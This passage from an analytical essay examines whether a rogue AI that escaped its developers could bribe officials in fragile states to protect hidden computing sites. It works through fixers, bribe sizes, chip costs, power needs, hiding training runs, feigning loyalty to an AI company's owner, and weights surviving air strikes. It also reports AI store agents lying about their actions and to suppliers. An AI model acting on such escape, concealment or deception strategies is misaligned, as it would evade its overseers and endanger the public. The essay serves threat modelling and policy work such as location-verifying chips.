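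Supervising people has been harder than hiring them. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own policy (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). An agent that loses track of a shop assistant's lateness would struggle to notice a fixer keeping part of every bribe. Better memory may solve that problem, but an AI without a physical presence also has to rely on what people tell it. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas corrected that mistake, but a fixer might have no reason to correct one.

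Persuasion is better studied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model that argued for a position, then rated their agreement with it out of 100. Conversations with one leading model changed opinions about 40 per cent more than a written message from the same model. A model the researchers optimised for persuasion shifted opinions by about 16 points on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

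These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants gave up nothing by changing their minds, whereas a general who takes a stranger's money risks prison or death. Officials in the historical cases also seldom needed an argument for taking bribes, but they did need to believe that the buyer would pay, keep quiet and still be there next year.

### Intermediaries who never meet their employer

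A fixer, who sells knowledge of whom to pay, can work for an employer he never sees as long as the money arrives. Offshore finance already works this way. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) describes chains in which a trust in Liechtenstein owns a company in Jersey, which controls others in the Cayman Islands, all for the benefit of one hidden owner. Many of the people who work in these chains know only the next company along.

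But a fixer who is the only link between the AI and a general can lie to both, telling the AI that the general has doubled his price and the general that the buyer has halved its offer. Suppose he handles $5 million a year in bribes, could disappear with one year's worth, and has a *d* of 0.8, like the secure ruler in the earlier model. He then stays honest only if his own fee is at least $1 million a year. If a foreign government also offers $50 million for information about the AI, the fee must be at least $11 million a year. The United States offered only $5 million for General Indjai of Guinea-Bissau, but it would presumably pay more for an AI that had escaped its developers' control.

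Traffickers deal with this problem partly by employing relatives and killing cheats. An AI has no relatives, and anyone it hired to threaten the fixer would be another intermediary who could betray it. It could compare the accounts of several fixers, but each additional fixer could talk to the police or a journalist.

The fixer might also decide that he doesn't need his employer. Once he knows the officials and holds the keys to the site, he could sell the computers or offer the same protection to another client. An AI with nobody else at the site would be easy to push out. Nobody knows how fixers would react to learning that their employer was an AI. Some might leave out of fear, while others might conclude that it couldn't retaliate if they betrayed it.

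### Striking a deal

The best test of AI bargaining is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company's AI, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents haggled with each other without consulting the employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

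Anthropic also ran versions in which some employees had a weaker model. For items that sold more than once, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model got $38 for it from the same buyer. The employees didn't notice the difference and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the results.

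If these results carry over, a capable AI might get better terms than a human buyer without the official realising it. But in the study, AIs bargained on both sides, and the people were colleagues who could be expected to deliver what they had sold. Skilled bargaining also has limited value when the seller can break the deal. If a ruler needs $10 million a year to leave the buyer's property alone, talking him down to $2 million makes him more likely to seize it.

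Officials would try to cheat the AI too. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked an earlier vending agent into giving away all its stock. A newer one, Vendo, did better when *Fortune* journalists tested it in 2026, rejecting a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event.

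Agents can also deceive. Daily Sabah reports that one of Andon Labs' earlier agents lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna lied about its own actions. Lying may win a single negotiation, but a buyer who needs an official's trust for years risks losing it if the lie is discovered.

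An unseen buyer with plenty of money also looks a lot like a police informant. American agents caught Rear Admiral Na Tchuto by posing as rich traffickers, and any officer who remembers that would want to meet the person in charge. An AI could reassure him by paying in advance, but then he could keep the money and do nothing. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases payment when set conditions are met, doesn't solve this because somebody trustworthy would still have to report whether the officer had blocked an investigation.

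### What an AI lacks, and what it has

Much of the protection in earlier cases depended on soldiers, family ties or a long record of trade. An AI has no troops, kin or reputation of its own, and it can't meet a ruler in person. It could hire guards or take over a respected company, but it would then depend on the guards' commander or the company's directors, who could make their own deal with the ruler.

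The AI's advantages are less certain than they seem. It can hold many conversations at once, although Vendo's confusion suggests that doing so reliably is harder. It doesn't want luxuries, so it wouldn't plunder its own organisation as the officers in Bissau did. But if it delegates to other AI systems, those may have aims of their own. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that a resource-hungry AI might hold back for that reason.

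Patience is the most disputed advantage. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that a digital system should care a great deal about the future because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI has good reason to hurry if it expects its developers to find it, or a better AI to overtake it within a year.

### Protection compared with the chips

How much protection an AI needs depends on what it wants the computers for. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. In May 2024, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would cost about $3 million, or roughly $42,000 a chip. At that price, the seizure condition p ≥ (1 − d)S gives these minimum payments:

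| Chips | Value of hardware | Secure ruler (d = 0.8), per year | Insecure ruler (d = 0.6), per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | $3 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 720 | $30 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| 10,000 | $417 million | $83 million | $167 million |
| 100,000 | $4.2 billion | $833 million | $1.7 billion |

The earlier estimate for protection was $8 million to $86 million a year. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the cost of one rack, so paying it to protect a single rack would make no sense. If all the money went to a secure ruler, the lowest figure would be enough to stop him seizing about 1,000 chips, and the highest about 10,000. A site with 100,000 chips would tempt him to break the deal unless the AI paid about ten times the highest estimate.

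The purchase price is only a rough guide to *S*, the ruler's gain from seizing the chips. Stolen chips sell at a discount, and their value falls as newer models appear, whereas a mine often becomes more valuable after the investor has built it. The risk of seizure would therefore be greatest soon after delivery. If resale prices fell by a third each year, the 10,000 chips would be worth about $124 million after three years, and the payment needed to protect them from a secure ruler would fall to $25 million.

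But the ruler could sell the AI as well as its chips. A great power might offer aid, debt relief or weapons in return for the site and everything on it. If that offer were worth $1 billion, the secure ruler would need at least $200 million a year to refuse it, even if the chips were worthless.

Electricity is another obstacle. A rack of this kind draws about 120 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need roughly 17 megawatts and 100,000 need 167, not counting cooling. In 2023 almost all of Guinea-Bissau's grid power came from a Turkish ship with generators of about 30 megawatts, and the capital lost power that October when the owner cut supplies over unpaid bills. A large training site would need its own power station, which is hard to hide and easy to damage. Kazakhstan turned against its bitcoin miners because they put this kind of demand on the grid.

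### Trade or plunder?

Thompson considers a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. He asks when it would trade for what it needs instead of taking it, and builds four simple models in which humans grow steadily weaker. In the first, governments can punish theft, and doing so harms them less than the theft would, so the AI buys what it wants.

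In the second and third cases, nobody can punish the AI, but it still gains by leaving people something. Taking everything would drive people to a rival AI if they could flee to one. If they had nowhere to go, it would leave them no reason to produce, which is why Olson's stationary bandit limits what he takes. Suppose the AI could either seize 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, or take 40 every year. Taking 40 every year is at least as good for the AI if it values a gain next year at two-thirds or more of the same gain this year.

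In the fourth model, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People who expect a robbery produce only enough to live on, so the AI does better to pay them in advance for goods that don't exist yet. This comes closest to a protection bargain, because nobody can steal a favour that an official hasn't done yet. But people in this model keep their promises because the AI can take what they have left if they default, and a general guarding an AI's computers doesn't have to fear that.

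So Thompson gives good reason to think that a misaligned AI would be willing to pay officials, but less reason to think that it could hold them to a deal. Officials also have reason to be wary, because in his second and third models an AI that nobody can punish never pays. A far-sighted ruler would see that a client might stop paying as it grew stronger, as the East India Company did with the emperor's tribute, and might act against it first.

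### Paying with services

An AI might do better to offer something the ruler can't get elsewhere. Some people in AI governance argue that AI-assisted coups will happen first in developing countries, which import the most advanced systems and have weaker safeguards against misuse. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. People who make this argument also cite United Fruit in Guatemala, though the company's influence probably didn't decide the 1954 coup.

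Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that coups have often needed only a few battalions, and argues that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could need even fewer people. The paper is mainly about humans who use AI to take power, but a ruler who owed his position to an AI's surveillance or planning would have the same reason to protect the AI that Touadéra has to keep Wagner.

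This is the strongest argument that a deal might last. Its weakness is that companies and friendly governments also sell AI, so a ruler could replace the AI with a less risky product. To keep its place, the AI would have to be much more capable than those products, or willing to do things they refuse to do. The ruler would also have to trust it with his secrets, and an AI that could help him survive a coup could presumably help someone else carry one out.

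### Stronger states

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI would have motives unlike a human enemy's and might be impossible to threaten. But its hosts would be as easy to threaten as any other actor's hosts. Cambodia handed Chen Zhi to China, and Thailand cut off power to scam compounds across its border. A protected AI would probably have fewer foreign backers than Chen or the compounds had, because both the United States and China would have reason to fear it. It could hardly play one against the other unless one of them hoped to use it.

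Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how that pressure could stop working. Smugglers might spread chips too widely for governments to find them, and some states might refuse to let anyone count theirs. Diplomacy, sanctions or the threat of force might deal with a few such states, but not with many. An air strike could also destroy a training site without destroying the AI. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

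For now, most computing power for AI is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett wants governments to require chips that work only if they can prove their location. Such chips could be disabled in a general's compound, just as SpaceX disabled Starlink terminals in Myanmar.

Stronger states may also act too late. Several secret arrangements in earlier cases lasted for years before anyone exposed them, while training a model takes months, so a deal of a year or two could give an AI enough time to train a successor. But a ruler who knew that the AI planned to leave might seize the chips first, since there would be no future payments to lose.

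*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a post on an internet forum, argues that a rogue AI has three tasks that interfere with each other: hiding, improving itself and gathering resources. Large training runs and purchases attract attention, while time spent hiding lets other AI projects get ahead. A commenter replied that training in secret isn't hard, since several AI companies have revealed nothing about their own runs. The poster agreed, but added that whoever supplies the data centre presumably knows the customer. A company can hide what it is training much more easily than it can hide the building, and an AI posing as a legitimate company could use that. The conflict would be most severe for a secret site in a fragile state, because it would have to bring thousands of valuable chips and a power supply to a place where both are scarce.

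The post also suggests that a rogue AI would do better to pretend to be loyal and join forces with the owner of an AI company. That owner would already have chips, money, lawyers and access to governments, so the AI would have little need for a general in a poor country. This is speculative, but such an alliance would avoid most of the difficulties with intermediaries and hardware, though the AI would then have to deceive the people who know it best.

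Nussbaum expects restricted AI work to move to lenient places, much as shipowners register ships in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules. Such a move seems more likely than buying a fragile state, because a lenient government can offer a legal business reliable power and enforceable contracts. Similarly, after China banned bitcoin mining, more of it moved to the United States than anywhere else.
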